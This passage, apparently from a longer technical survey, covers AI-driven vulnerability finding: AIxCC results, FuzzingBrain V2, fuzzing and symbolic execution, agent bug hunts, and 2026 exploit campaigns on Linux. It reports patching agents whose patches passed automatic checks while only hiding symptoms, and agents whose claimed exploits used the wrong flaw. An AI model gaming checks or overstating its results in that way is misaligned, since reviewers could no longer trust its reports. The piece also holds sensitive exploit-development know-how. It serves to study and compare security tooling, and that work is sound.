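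The competing systems found 32 of the 34 flaws that fuzzing found, plus 22 that fuzzing missed. Three abilities account for most of those 22.

**Using a code change as a hint.** Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans. One was in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program of about 450,000 lines, where the organisers had hidden a buffer overflow in a change of 373 lines. A language model could read the change, notice the missing length check and write an input aimed at it. The fuzzer did not use the hint and searched all the code its harness could reach. In two of the curl challenges, the systems worked out how to reach the flaw even though the calls in the source code did not show the path, because the program chose which function to call while it was running.

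**Language models can write input in complicated formats.** One of the PDFBox flaws let a document make the program fetch a file or web address chosen by the attacker. The malicious instruction had to be in an XML form inside a valid PDF. Random changes to such a file nearly always break one of the two formats. A language model can learn both formats from its training data or from the code that reads them, then write a short program that builds the file.

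**Satisfying a logical condition.** Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, had a flaw that let an archive place files outside the intended folder. The library cleaned up each file name before decoding it, instead of after. An attacker could therefore write `../`, which means "go up one folder", as `%2e%2e%2f`. The clean-up step misses that string, and decoding then turns it back into `../`. A fuzzer that produces only half the string reaches no new code, so it discards that input.

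The last obstacle resembles the four-byte check in front of `greet`, which the 2016 systems got past with symbolic execution. Only Team Atlanta still combined fuzzing with symbolic execution in 2025. Six teams instead had language models create starting inputs for their fuzzers, usually by writing Python scripts that generate them. Some did this specifically when a fuzzer was stuck at a check.

The comparison is not entirely fair to either side. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while the competing systems had to divide their time among as many as 55 harnesses in one project. But the 22 are the combined finds of seven systems, compared with a single fuzzer that had no symbolic executor and no information about which lines had changed. A directed fuzzer, which steers towards chosen lines, could have used that information in the 15 delta-scan cases. The 22 therefore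 measure what the systems added to plain fuzzing, and the gain over the best possible rule-based system is probably smaller.

Zhang and colleagues still attribute most of the gain to language models, because most teams beat the baseline although few had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Their best example is FuzzingBrain, which used only ordinary parallel fuzzing and language models but found several flaws that fuzzing had missed.

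Because of simple engineering mistakes, the systems missed flaws that fuzzing could find. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an arithmetic overflow, and only Trail of Bits ran the sanitizer that detects those. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs of it. Wireshark produced 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a system's disk or memory.

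Neither fuzzing nor any of the systems found the remaining seven flaws. Two were in curl and required the input to pass through steps such as encryption with a key hidden in the source code. Language models tried to do these calculations without running code and kept getting them wrong. The other five were in Java, mostly reached through one PDFBox harness where an easily triggered hang kept stopping the search before it could reach the deeper flaws.

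### Patches that passed and patches that were right

Zhang and colleagues also used two simple agents as a baseline for patching. They gave the agents a working proof and the sanitizer's report for each of the 63 flaws, and let each agent try three times. The agents were Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent with prompts written for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and their combined model use cost about $341.

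Claude Code correctly fixed 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval fixed 31, covering 36 different flaws between them. Most of these needed only a standard fix close to where the program crashed, such as a length check or a safer setting for an XML parser.

The expert review described earlier rejected 37.7% of the Claude Code patches that passed the automatic checks and 45.6% of MultiRetrieval's. Without that review, Claude Code would have appeared to fix 84% of the flaws and MultiRetrieval 90%, so MultiRetrieval would have looked better. The true figures were 52% for Claude Code and 49% for MultiRetrieval.

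Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. To stop infinite loops, for example, the agents tended to add a fixed limit on the number of iterations. Other rejected patches changed the program's behaviour. One patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images, which none of the project's tests checked.

The competing systems fixed 43 flaws in total, including 16 that neither agent could fix. They failed on nine that at least one agent had fixed, mostly because they never found the flaw or ran out of time, rather than because they wrote poor patches. Team Atlanta, for example, allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark used up most of that.

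The teams' patch accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the systems had a lower rate of wrong patches than the simple agents, but the two rates were measured differently. Human reviewers judged the agents' patches, while the teams' accuracy figures in the table come from the contest's scoring rules, which rely on automatic tests. A patch like the one that spoiled libavif's colours could pass those tests. The rules also marked surplus patches as inaccurate, which made some teams look worse than they were. Theori and FuzzingBrain submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

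Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches, far fewer than the leading teams submitted. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which may have helped.

### Verdicts on 13 alarms

Eight of the 13 alarms described real flaws. BugBuster judged 10 of the 13 correctly and Artiphishell judged 9. A system that called every alarm real would have judged 8 correctly, so neither result is strong evidence of skill. Thirteen alarms are also too few to rank the teams.

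BugBuster, Artiphishell and Lacrosse asked a language model to judge whether an alarm was real or false. Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain mainly looked for a proof of vulnerability at the location given in the alarm. If they had one, they called the alarm real, and if not, they usually gave no verdict. This approach could never earn points for the five false alarms. Its "real" verdicts weren't always right either, since Atlantis mistakenly matched proofs to two of the false alarms.

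Theori checked each alarm against its own list of suspected flaws. It called an alarm false if nothing matched, but changed the verdict if evidence turned up later.

Grouping went better, with 91 of 99 groups correct across all teams. This was largely because each system made its patches from its own proofs, so it did not have to work out which belonged together. Of the eight wrong groups, seven failed because the patch did not work and one because the system had linked the wrong items.

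### Whether models should replace older tools or supplement them

Shortly before the results came out, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* sorted the seven teams by whether they thought language models should replace or supplement the traditional tools. The company based its account on interviews with the teams and had not seen its rivals' code, but the later study of that code broadly supports the account.

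Trail of Bits wanted language models to supplement older tools. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used a model only where the older tools did badly, for example to write starting inputs that a fuzzer would be unlikely to produce. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they thought a cheaper one was good enough for small, well-defined problems. This design keeps the unpredictable part of the system small, so the fuzzer keeps running even when the model's output is poor.

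In Theori's system, language models directed the work. The static analyser Infer and several language models suggested thousands of possible flaws, and agents then chose which to pursue, wrote inputs to trigger them and patched the code. A fuzzer ran in parallel, using the agents' failed attempts as starting inputs. The argument for this design is that many flaws depend on what the code is meant to do, and a fuzzer has no information about that. An agent can investigate and patch such a flaw even if no engineer planned each step in advance.

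Team Atlanta chose to include any technique that found something the others did not. Its system, Atlantis, ran several independent bug finders that shared their inputs, and eight patching agents of different designs, so that if one method failed, another might succeed. This approach led to a large system with many parts that could break, and to the highest bill of the seven finalists, at about $103,000.

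Zhang and colleagues found that stability and accuracy decided the ranking, rather than the teams' approaches. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Buttercup stopped working after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth. Atlanta's system, Atlantis, kept working to the end and built up most of its wide lead in the phases after its closest rivals had stopped. BugBuster earned the second-highest score for proofs but finished sixth because of a bug in the part that submitted its patches.

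Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because its submissions were more accurate. Before the deduction for inaccurate submissions, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. The deduction took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits. This may count slightly against Theori's approach, because its system could submit patches for flaws it had not proved. But much of the deduction probably came from duplicates, which any design could produce.

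Zhang and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, found that the winner's reliability was decisive. They include members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, as well as people from the FuzzingBrain team and the organisers, and these ties could have influenced the finding. But it doesn't rest on their judgment alone, because the contest's own records show when each system stopped sending data.

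The Java challenges are a somewhat fairer test, since the organisers released all but one of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. The two teams that relied most on language models scored highest for proofs on these challenges, Theori with 31.6 points and FuzzingBrain with 29.7. Atlantis had 27.0, Buttercup 21.3, and BugBuster, which used its models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs, 21.1. This fits the baseline, in which fuzzing did poorly on Java. The advantage is small, though, and Atlantis earned its points even though a fault kept it from working on the document library POI, which held seven of the 23 Java flaws.

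The C results support the opposite conclusion. Atlantis scored 52.6 for proofs and BugBuster 49.1, against 22.7 for Theori and 22.6 for FuzzingBrain. Theori's shutdown and its apparent trouble with Wireshark explain part of its low score. But fuzzing could find three quarters of the C flaws, so a system that kept its fuzzers running could score well with little else.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied the baseline techniques and nothing else would have finished in the top three. That system would in effect be a fuzzer that finds flaws and a simple agent that patches them, which is close to what the supplement camp proposed. It would have missed most of the Java flaws.

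All seven systems combined language models with older tools, so no team fully tested whether models could replace those tools. The teams' spending on models did not match their design philosophies either. Trail of Bits spent about $21,000 on them and Theori about $11,500, although Theori's system ran for longer. All the teams approached patching in much the same way, using a language model to write the patches and older tools to help locate the cause and test the result.

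### FuzzingBrain V2 on the same flaws

Running one system with parts switched off tests the dispute more directly. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *FuzzingBrain V2* with a rebuilt version of the system that had come fourth. The rebuilt system found 36 of the final's 40 C flaws. By their count, Team Atlanta had found 29 in the contest and the first FuzzingBrain 14.

The new system analyzes a program one function at a time, because a language model given several functions tends to overlook some of them. One agent writes a short description of each suspected error and its location. A second agent examines these suspicions and discards only those it is certain are false. A third writes Python code to generate inputs that should trigger the flaw, runs them, and tries again using the results. Meanwhile, a fuzzer alters the failed inputs in case one was close to triggering the flaw.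 The agents recorded about 1,000 separate suspicions across the 40 flaws, and the second agent forwarded 96 of them.

The 36 included the two curl flaws on which every system in the final had failed. For one, the agent found the encryption key in the source code, wrote a program to encrypt the message correctly, and reached the flaw in 108 attempts. Tools for running code removed the difficulty that the 2025 systems had with such calculations.

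Sheng and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | C flaws found, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 36 |
| Without the fuzzer that searches broadly in the background | 35 |
| Without the agent that checks suspicions | 30 |
| Without tools that show what the program did when it ran | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer that tests and alters the agents' inputs | 19 |

Broad fuzzing helped the system find only one more flaw, although the system took about twice as long without it. This supports Theori's side of the argument. Removing the system's ability to run and observe the program hurt performance far more, so the language models still depended on some of the older tools.

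FuzzingBrain V2's score of 36 out of 40 is less of an advance over the contest than it appears. Sheng and colleagues told their system which harness and sanitizer would expose each flaw, whereas the systems in the contest had to try every combination. Their system also used newer models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per flaw, Claude Code found 26 of the 40. Sheng and colleagues did not include plain fuzzing as a baseline, but in the earlier study it found 30 of the same 40 C flaws when given the right harness, four more than Claude Code and only six fewer than FuzzingBrain V2. The fuzzer had three runs of up to six hours for each harness, while FuzzingBrain V2 had two to four hours per challenge.

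The flaws were probably public by then as well. Carney had scheduled the release of the challenge code for October 2025, provided that maintainers had first been told about any real flaws in it. By May 2026, when the paper appeared, the team's website, FuzzingBrain, had a link to what the team described as the complete collection. The challenges were publicly available in AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* by August 2026, but the archive gives no release date. It is therefore uncertain whether they were public before the experiments, and less likely that they were public early enough for the models to have trained on them. The paper does not discuss either possibility.

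The developers' knowledge is a more serious problem. They had competed in the final, and three of them helped write the study that explains which flaws every team missed and why. They therefore knew what their system would have to overcome when they designed it, even if the models had never been exposed to the flaws.

Testing on previously unknown flaws avoids both problems. Sheng and colleagues ran FuzzingBrain V2 on current open-source software, with a budget of about $200 per project, and report finding 41 such flaws in 19 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 26 of them and fixed 23 when the paper appeared. One flaw was in a text-conversion library whose existing harness always supplied a large enough output buffer, so fuzzing with that harness could never have exposed it. FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a new harness with a very small buffer and found the overflow within 12 minutes.

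## Finding inputs that make a program fail

A fuzzer can find only the bugs that its harness and feedback allow it to reach. The overflow in the text-conversion library therefore went undetected until FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a different harness. Following one search input by input shows where else a fuzzer gets stuck and how a symbolic executor or a language model can help.

### The fuzzing loop

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, divide a fuzzer's work into five phases:

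1. The build adds counters to the program, so that each run leaves a record of the branches it took. It usually adds a sanitizer too.
2. The fuzzer loads a pool of starting inputs and drops those that only repeat what others do.
3. It picks one input from the pool, usually favouring those whose altered copies have reached new code before.
4. It makes a copy and flips bits, overwrites bytes, or inserts and deletes blocks.
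5. It runs the program on the copy, saves the copy as a finding if the program crashes or hangs, adds it to the pool if it reached a new branch, and returns to phase 3.

The pool of saved inputs makes fuzzing faster than guessing. Suppose a file must begin with the letters G, I and F, and the program checks them one at a time. Guessing all three at once takes 256³ tries on average, or about 16.8 million. With a pool, an input that gets the G right takes a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and can then look for the I. If each try changes only the byte being checked, finding all three letters takes about 3 × 256 = 768 tries.

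### A check on four bytes

The pool doesn't help when a program checks several bytes together. This function puts such a check in front of `greet`, the function with the missing length check:

```c
void handle(uint8_t *in, size_t n) {
    if (n < 5) return;
    if (read32(in) == 0x4B1D5EED)
        greet((char *)in + 4);
}
```

Here `read32` turns the first four bytes into one number, lowest byte first, and the harness adds a closing zero to every input. An input with three of the four bytes right takes the same branch as one with none right, so the fuzzer discards both. If every run makes a fresh guess at the four bytes, each has a 1 in 2³² chance of success. At 10,000 runs a second, the average wait is 2³² ÷ 10,000 ≈ 429,000 seconds, or about five days. Random guesses repeat themselves, so the chance of having succeeded after *N* runs is

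1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ᴺ,

which is only about 63% after those five days. With an eight-byte constant, the average wait would be 58 million years.

A symbolic executor handles the same function as follows:

1. It treats the input bytes as unknowns b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, and the length *n* as another unknown.
2. At the first branch it splits, and one copy continues with the condition *n* ≥ 5.
3. At the second branch, that copy splits again. One side carries the condition b₀ + 2⁸b₁ + 2¹⁶b₂ + 2²⁴b₃ = 0x4B1D5EED.
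4. Inside `greet`, the executor adds the condition for an overflow, which is that b₄ to b₂₇ are all non-zero.
5. The solver returns the bytes ED, 5E, 1D and 4B, followed by 24 letters.

The solver needs a fraction of a second, because only one value fits each of the first four bytes. Fuzzers have since gained ways to solve the same problem with less computation. Some split the comparison into four single-byte checks when they build the program, which cuts the search to about 4 × 256 tries. Others copy constants from the program into inputs. A plain four-byte check is therefore a poor test of whether a language model is needed.

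A program that decompresses its input before it calls `handle` is a better test. Each byte that `handle` checks comes from many loops and table look-ups over the compressed bytes. The executor has to split at each of those loops, and the solver has to work backwards through all of them. Encryption is at least as bad, because its designers meant it to be hard to reverse. A fuzzer does no better, because changing one compressed byte usually makes the whole input invalid.

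A language model that reads the code can avoid the equations. It can recognise that the program uses a standard decompressor and write a script that runs the matching compressor:

```python
import struct, zlib
body = struct.pack("<I", 0x4B1D5EED) + b"A" * 24
open("input.bin", "wb").write(zlib.compress(body))
```

A programmer could also write these three lines, but the model can do it for hundreds of programs without a specialist reading each one. The same approach works on encryption if the key is in the source code, as it was in the curl challenge that FuzzingBrain V2 solved. If the program accepts only messages signed with a secret stored elsewhere, neither a solver nor a script will get past the check.

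The script also makes the fuzzer useful again. If the fuzzer alters `body` before the script compresses it, every altered input arrives intact.

### What fuzzers and solvers have found without language models

OSS-Fuzz, the Google service from which the AI Cyber Challenge took its projects, has the largest public record of any fuzzing effort. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts its total at over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects since 2016. For each one, the service stored an input that triggers the flaw, reported the flaw to the developers and kept testing until a fix worked. But the search can be slow. *CyberGym* cites a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects.

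Mayhem, which later won the Cyber Grand Challenge, made a much quicker pass over far more programs. Its developers ran it on all 37,391 programs in the Debian Linux distribution. Brumley reports that these runs caused 2.6 million crashes, which the team traced to 13,875 new bugs, at a cost of 28 cents per bug. For 250 of the bugs, Mayhem also produced an exploit that opened a command shell, at a cost of $21 per exploit.

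These figures are approximate. Brumley reports three years of processor time in total and five minutes per program, but five minutes for each of 37,391 programs adds up to only about 130 days. He also doesn't say how many of the bugs Debian's maintainers confirmed or fixed. Even so, the scan shows that a rule-based tool can find shallow bugs with little processor time per program in software that nobody has tested this way.

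### Harnesses and generators written by language models

Language models were first used in this work to assist fuzzers. One use is writing harnesses. In Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen project, a model writes a harness, then uses the compiler's error messages to fix it. Yu and colleagues describe promising success rates for this kind of repair, but warn that models sometimes write invalid harnesses. They also describe a related system, CKGFuzzer, which maps how a library's functions relate so that the model can choose which ones to call together.

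That text-conversion overflow is the clearest gain over a fuzzing baseline, but the labour saved may matter more. According to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'*, OpenAI claims that engineers can now set up systematic fuzzing of a project within a day and compare several versions of a program in days instead of weeks or months. OpenAI sells the models that do this, and its claim is about speed, not the number of flaws found.

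Models can also write input generators, which are programs that produce an endless supply of varied, valid inputs. Yu and colleagues describe G2Fuzz, which has a model write generators for images, audio files or PDFs when the fuzzer AFL++ stops making progress, and ChatAFL, which extracts a network protocol's grammar from its published standard. Both systems still repeatedly alter inputs and keep those that reach new code, as fuzzers usually do.

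*Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) tested whether a good enough generator makes that loop unnecessary. A coding agent read the source of seven Java libraries and programs, wrote a generator for each, ran it and improved it. One of the seven was a compiler for ChocoPy, a small version of Python in which every variable has a declared type. A generator can deliberately produce two classes in which one overrides the other's method with a different signature, which random changes to a ChocoPy program hardly ever do.

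In one version of the experiment, the agent also received a ranking of the branches that mattered most. The score of a branch outcome *b* was

dom(*b*) = |R(*b*) ∩ D(*b*)|,

where R(*b*) is the set of code blocks that the program can reach after *b*, and D(*b*) is the set that it can reach only through *b*. One outcome in ChocoPy's type checker scored 40 and the alternative scored 10, but only 24 of the 822 saved inputs that got that far took the more valuable one. To reach it, a program had to add two lists with different types of element, so the agent knew what its generator should produce more often.

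The agent's generators reached more branches than human-written ones on six of the seven targets, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Adding the coverage-guided loop significantly improved every human-written generator, but in most cases it raised the coverage of the agent's generators by less than 3%, which was not significant. The ranking mattered less than expected. It helped agents improve on their first attempts, but agents without it eventually reached about the same coverage.

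Vikram's result is good evidence that a model can replace one expensive kind of human work, but weaker evidence against the fuzzing loop, because it measures branches reached rather than flaws found. A generator built to produce valid programs may also avoid the malformed input that makes many parsers fail.

### Searching for variants of known bugs

Programmers often make the same mistake in several places, so an old bug report can show where to look for a new bug. Static analysers can find the new bug if its code resembles the old code, and fuzzers can start from the input that triggered the old bug. Google's Big Sleep uses language-model agents instead. It has found vulnerabilities in the database SQLite and in Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser. Park and Yun (2026) note in *Agentic Fuzzing* that Google has not disclosed how Big Sleep works.

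Park and Yun built a public counterpart, AFuzz, and ran it mainly on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. One agent reads an old bug report, the patch and the input that triggered the bug, and records which assumption failed. A second looks for other code that depends on the same assumption. A third writes test programs and runs them until one misbehaves or the agent stops trying. A fourth repeats the test and rejects results that depend on debugging features or disabled protections.

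In one of the old bugs, which came from Big Sleep, a compiler inside V8 stored a count in 16 bits even though the count could exceed 65,535, the largest value 16 bits can hold. AFuzz found the same error in another V8 compiler, where the code looked different and the trigger was a WebAssembly program instead of a JavaScript one. A fuzzer that altered the old JavaScript would not have produced the WebAssembly program, and a static rule written for the first compiler would not have matched the code in the second. Google paid an $11,000 bounty for the report.

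In about a month of running time, AFuzz worked through about 750 old bugs and found 40 new ones, three of which other people had already reported. V8's developers had fixed 28 and confirmed 2 when the paper appeared. Most of the 40 were not proven security risks. Four earned bounties, and six affected only experimental features that users must switch on.

As a baseline, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines, for 72 hours, and it found nothing. This comparison is weak on its own, because Fuzzilli covered 17.85% of the code in that time and AFuzz ran for a month. At the $19 to $28 that AFuzz's agents spent on each old bug in later tests, the month would have cost roughly $14,000 to $21,000. Google's own fuzzers, which test V8 continuously, are a much stronger baseline. They had missed most of the 40 bugs, but they found one of the three duplicates a day before AFuzz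 reported it.

Much of the agents' success depended on the old bugs. When Park and Yun removed them and told the agents to search V8 freely, the agents found 1, 1 and 0 bugs at three levels of reasoning effort, at a cost of about $1,000 per level. With the old bugs, they found 3, 2 and 4. These counts are too small to support fine distinctions. In one test, choosing the old bugs at random led to six finds per 100, while the method Park and Yun had designed to pick a varied set led to three.

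Bugs from one program can also help find bugs in another. AFuzz started from 100 old V8 bugs for each engine and found 5 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, including one duplicate, and 14 in Safari's. Software with few public bug reports offers less to start from. OpenAI describes a similar system, built with Trail of Bits, that uses the public history of vulnerabilities to search many projects and sends the strongest candidates to engineers. OpenAI reports "many additional issues" but gives no comparison to fuzzing.

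### Agents that read the code and then prove the flaw

An agent can also look for flaws by reading the code, without starting from an old bug or a fuzzer. In the simple version that *Revelio* describes, a separate agent reads each file and lists possible flaws, a filter removes the weakest, and further agents try to write an input that triggers each of the rest. The sanitizer then confirms which suspected flaws are real, at least for memory errors. FuzzingBrain V2 works similarly and found six more of the contest's C flaws than plain fuzzing did.

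CyberGym tests the proving half of this task on a larger scale, using 1,507 memory-safety flaws that Wang and colleagues took from OSS-Fuzz's records of 188 C and C++ projects. In the main test, an agent receives the flawed code and a short description of the flaw, including its type and rough location. It must produce an input that triggers a sanitizer in the flawed version but not in the fixed one. The second condition rules out inputs that crash the program through some other bug.

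The benchmark also has one harder level and two easier ones. At level 0, the agent gets no description and must find a flaw for itself. At level 2, it gets the description and the chain of function calls that led to the original crash, and at level 3 it also gets the patch.

The first scores, from 2025, were low. The best combination without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 in the agent framework OpenHands, solved 17.9%. GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting. Models specially trained for software engineering solved at most 2%. Most of the successes involved short inputs and few steps. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have since adopted the benchmark for evaluating new models. The campaigns of 2026 make the 2025 scores a poor guide to what current models can do.

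CyberGym can't show whether agents outperform fuzzers, because a fuzzer had already found every flaw in it. An agent's success within hours also isn't directly comparable with the fuzzers' median of 324 days, because the agent starts with a description of the flaw. A closer comparison is with human experts, who need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

While trying to reproduce known flaws, the agents also found 10 zero-days and 17 old patches that had not fully worked. Wang and colleagues then let agents search 431 open-source projects freely, and the agents found 25 more zero-days. If OSS-Fuzz was already testing those projects, continuous fuzzing had not yet found these 25 flaws.

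### Developers' claims and maintainers' confirmations in 2026

In 2026 the companies that build the largest models began to run such searches themselves, on a scale no university could afford. Their counts need careful reading, because a "finding" can mean anything from an agent's unconfirmed report to a flaw that maintainers have fixed.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The OpenBSD project has patched the bug, which independently confirms this finding.

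According to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by mid-June 2026. The company counted 23,019 findings and estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. It had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had patched 97. If all these figures describe the same search, Anthropic had reported about 7% of its findings, and maintainers had fixed about 6% of what it reported. So few fixes do little to confirm the total of 23,019, which is Anthropic's own count, but they don't show that the other findings are false, because checking and fixing take time and maintainers already had a backlog.

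Working with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a vulnerability in Firefox's JavaScript engine in twenty minutes. Anthropic's security team later reported that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. The second result doesn't show how well the model finds flaws, since it started from ones that other people had already described.

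OpenAI published the more detailed account. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from 4 November 2026, describes a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with a model that the company had not yet released. The run took place in mid-October and had several stages, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) lays out:

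1. Agents picked the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security, about 7% of more than 40 million lines.
2. Other agents read that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine. It reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%, in 30 hours.
4. Agents then tested the most promising bugs on machines with a normal distribution's protections switched on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.
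5. After grouping the exploits by their underlying flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities and had the system write a patch for each.

A working exploit is much stronger evidence of a flaw than an agent's opinion, and stronger than a sanitizer report, but it must use the assigned flaw. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes. Human reviewers found that 20 had used a different, unknown flaw. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended bug. Without such a check, a system can count one flaw many times and write patches for bugs it has not proved.

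When OpenAI finished its ten-day scan and manual analysis, the kernel's maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main code. Patches for another 43 were waiting, and people were reporting or publicly discussing 299. A substantial share of the flaws are therefore real, but it is unclear how many the maintainers learned of from OpenAI, because other researchers were searching the same code with similar models. For the remaining flaws, the evidence in November 2026 was OpenAI's tests and the review by its security researchers.

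TechSpot (2026) reports on a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, that shows how many fixed flaws per kernel release have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The number stayed near 500 for several years and has risen to nearly 2,000, which TechSpot attributes to AI systems. The chart includes only flaws whose fixes maintainers accepted, so a model's developer cannot inflate the number by reporting suspected flaws.

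Neither company's totals show how many of the flaws a fuzzer would have found for the same money. The kernel run selected targets that an ordinary user could reach, and a kernel fuzzer given the same targets and $1.2 million of computing time would be a hard baseline to beat.

### What one find costs

OpenAI's run cost $1,213,430 at the prices it charges for model use, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Mayhem's figure of 28 cents is about 4,600 times lower, though the table shows how much that gap depends on what counts as a find. Mayhem's totals are calculated from Brumley's unit costs.

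| Search | What counts as one find | Finds | Total cost | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem on Debian | A new bug | 13,875 | about $3,900 | $0.28 |
| Mayhem on Debian | An exploit that opens a shell | 250 | about $5,300 | $21 |
| AFuzz on V8, one agent | A genuine bug | 8 | $994 | about $124 |
| AFuzz on V8, four agents | A genuine bug | 3 | $986 | about $329 |
| OpenAI on Linux, July 2026 | A flaw with an exploit for full control | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
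| OpenAI on Linux, October 2026 | A flaw with an exploit for full control | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |

Comparing exploits with exploits reduces the ratio from about 4,600 to about 60, but the remaining difference isn't a measure of efficiency. Mayhem's 250 successes came from a pool of 37,391 programs, many of which had probably never been fuzzed, and opening a shell through a small utility may give an attacker no new access. OpenAI's agents had to defeat the protections of one of the most closely examined programs in the world. OpenAI's total also includes the cost of writing patches, which Mayhem did not attempt on Debian.

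The cost per bug also depends on how long the search runs. Five minutes of searching finds the bugs that are easiest to find, and running Mayhem for another five minutes would probably have found fewer, at a higher cost each. Neither total includes the cost of the people who built the system or checked its results. DARPA's $152 per task is no better as a common measure, because it combines proofs, patches and verdicts.

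The July figures come from Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, and are for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two runs searched similar code under similar rules, the cost per find fell by nearly 60% in three months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that a still earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had produced just over 24 such exploits in June. Enter.co also reports a separate attempt at kernelCTF, Google's programme that pays for kernel exploits. OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits that it considered valid for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Google's decision on them would be a useful outside check.

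Developers can make a search look cheap by counting only the cost of the successful run. Anthropic, as quoted by the forum commenter johnfn, says that the run that found its most critical OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but that it could not have known in advance which of a thousand runs would succeed. Together, the runs cost just under $20,000 and led to several dozen other findings. The bug therefore cost between a few hundred dollars and nearly $20,000, depending on how much the other findings were worth.

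### What fuzzers still do better

Fuzzers remain far cheaper per attempt. One processor core running 10,000 inputs a second tries 36 million an hour, whereas AFuzz spent between $3 and $28 on each old bug it examined. A project can therefore leave a fuzzer running for years and test every new version. OSS-Fuzz updates its copies of projects daily, so it can catch a new mistake soon after a programmer makes it and later confirm that the fix works. Repeating a $1.2 million search after each change to the kernel would be impractical.

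A fuzzer's pool also records everything it has reached, so the next run continues from there. Agents tend to return to the same ideas. When Park and Yun's agents searched without old bugs to guide them, between 19% and 27% of their suspicions repeated earlier ones, and AFuzz needed a separate database to detect the repeats. Agents are also inconsistent. Park and Yun repeated the searches that had found 21 bugs in AFuzz's tests, five times each, and the best version found the bug again in only 32 of 105 attempts. Fuzzers also vary by chance, but another attempt takes little compute.

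Every crash that a fuzzer reports comes with an input that anyone can replay. An agent that reads code starts with suspected vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's agents could not reproduce 584 of their 2,308. But a fuzzer doesn't identify why the program failed. AFuzz reported a V8 bug a day after Google's fuzzers had found it, and one of V8's developers thanked Park and Yun because the fuzzers had given no explanation.

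A fuzzer can find failures that neither a programmer nor a model would suspect, because it doesn't need a hypothesis about what might be wrong. It can also improve the inputs an agent writes. An agent may build a valid file that reaches the right function but miss the exact length or value that causes an overflow, and a fuzzer can try thousands of nearby values in a second. FuzzingBrain V2 did far worse without the fuzzer that altered its agents' inputs in this way.

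## Spotting vulnerable code by reading it

A tool that reads code can examine functions that no fuzzer reaches, but it has no crash to confirm what it suspects.

### From source to sink

A static analyser such as GitHub's CodeQL looks for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous when it receives such data. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, explain that CodeQL stores the code as a relational database and runs queries on it. A query for the overflow in `greet` would work like this:

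1. It marks the sources, such as any buffer that `recv` fills with bytes from the network.
2. It marks the sinks, such as the second argument of any `strcpy` into an array of fixed size.
3. It follows the data from each source through assignments, function arguments and return values.
4. It drops any path that passes a known safeguard, such as a check on the string's length.
5. It reports every remaining path that reaches a sink.

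People wrote the lists of sources, sinks and safeguards, and a gap in any of them can hide a flaw. Suppose the program receives its names like this:

```c
void on_hello(conn *c) {
    char *name = conn_text(c);
    greet(name);
}
```

`conn_text` is the project's own wrapper around `recv`. If the analyser has the wrapper's source code, it may be able to follow the bytes from `recv` to `strcpy`. If the project uses `conn_text` from a compiled library, the analyser has only the function's name, which is not on its list of sources, so it treats `name` as harmless and reports nothing. Adding `conn_text` to the list would expose the flaw, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

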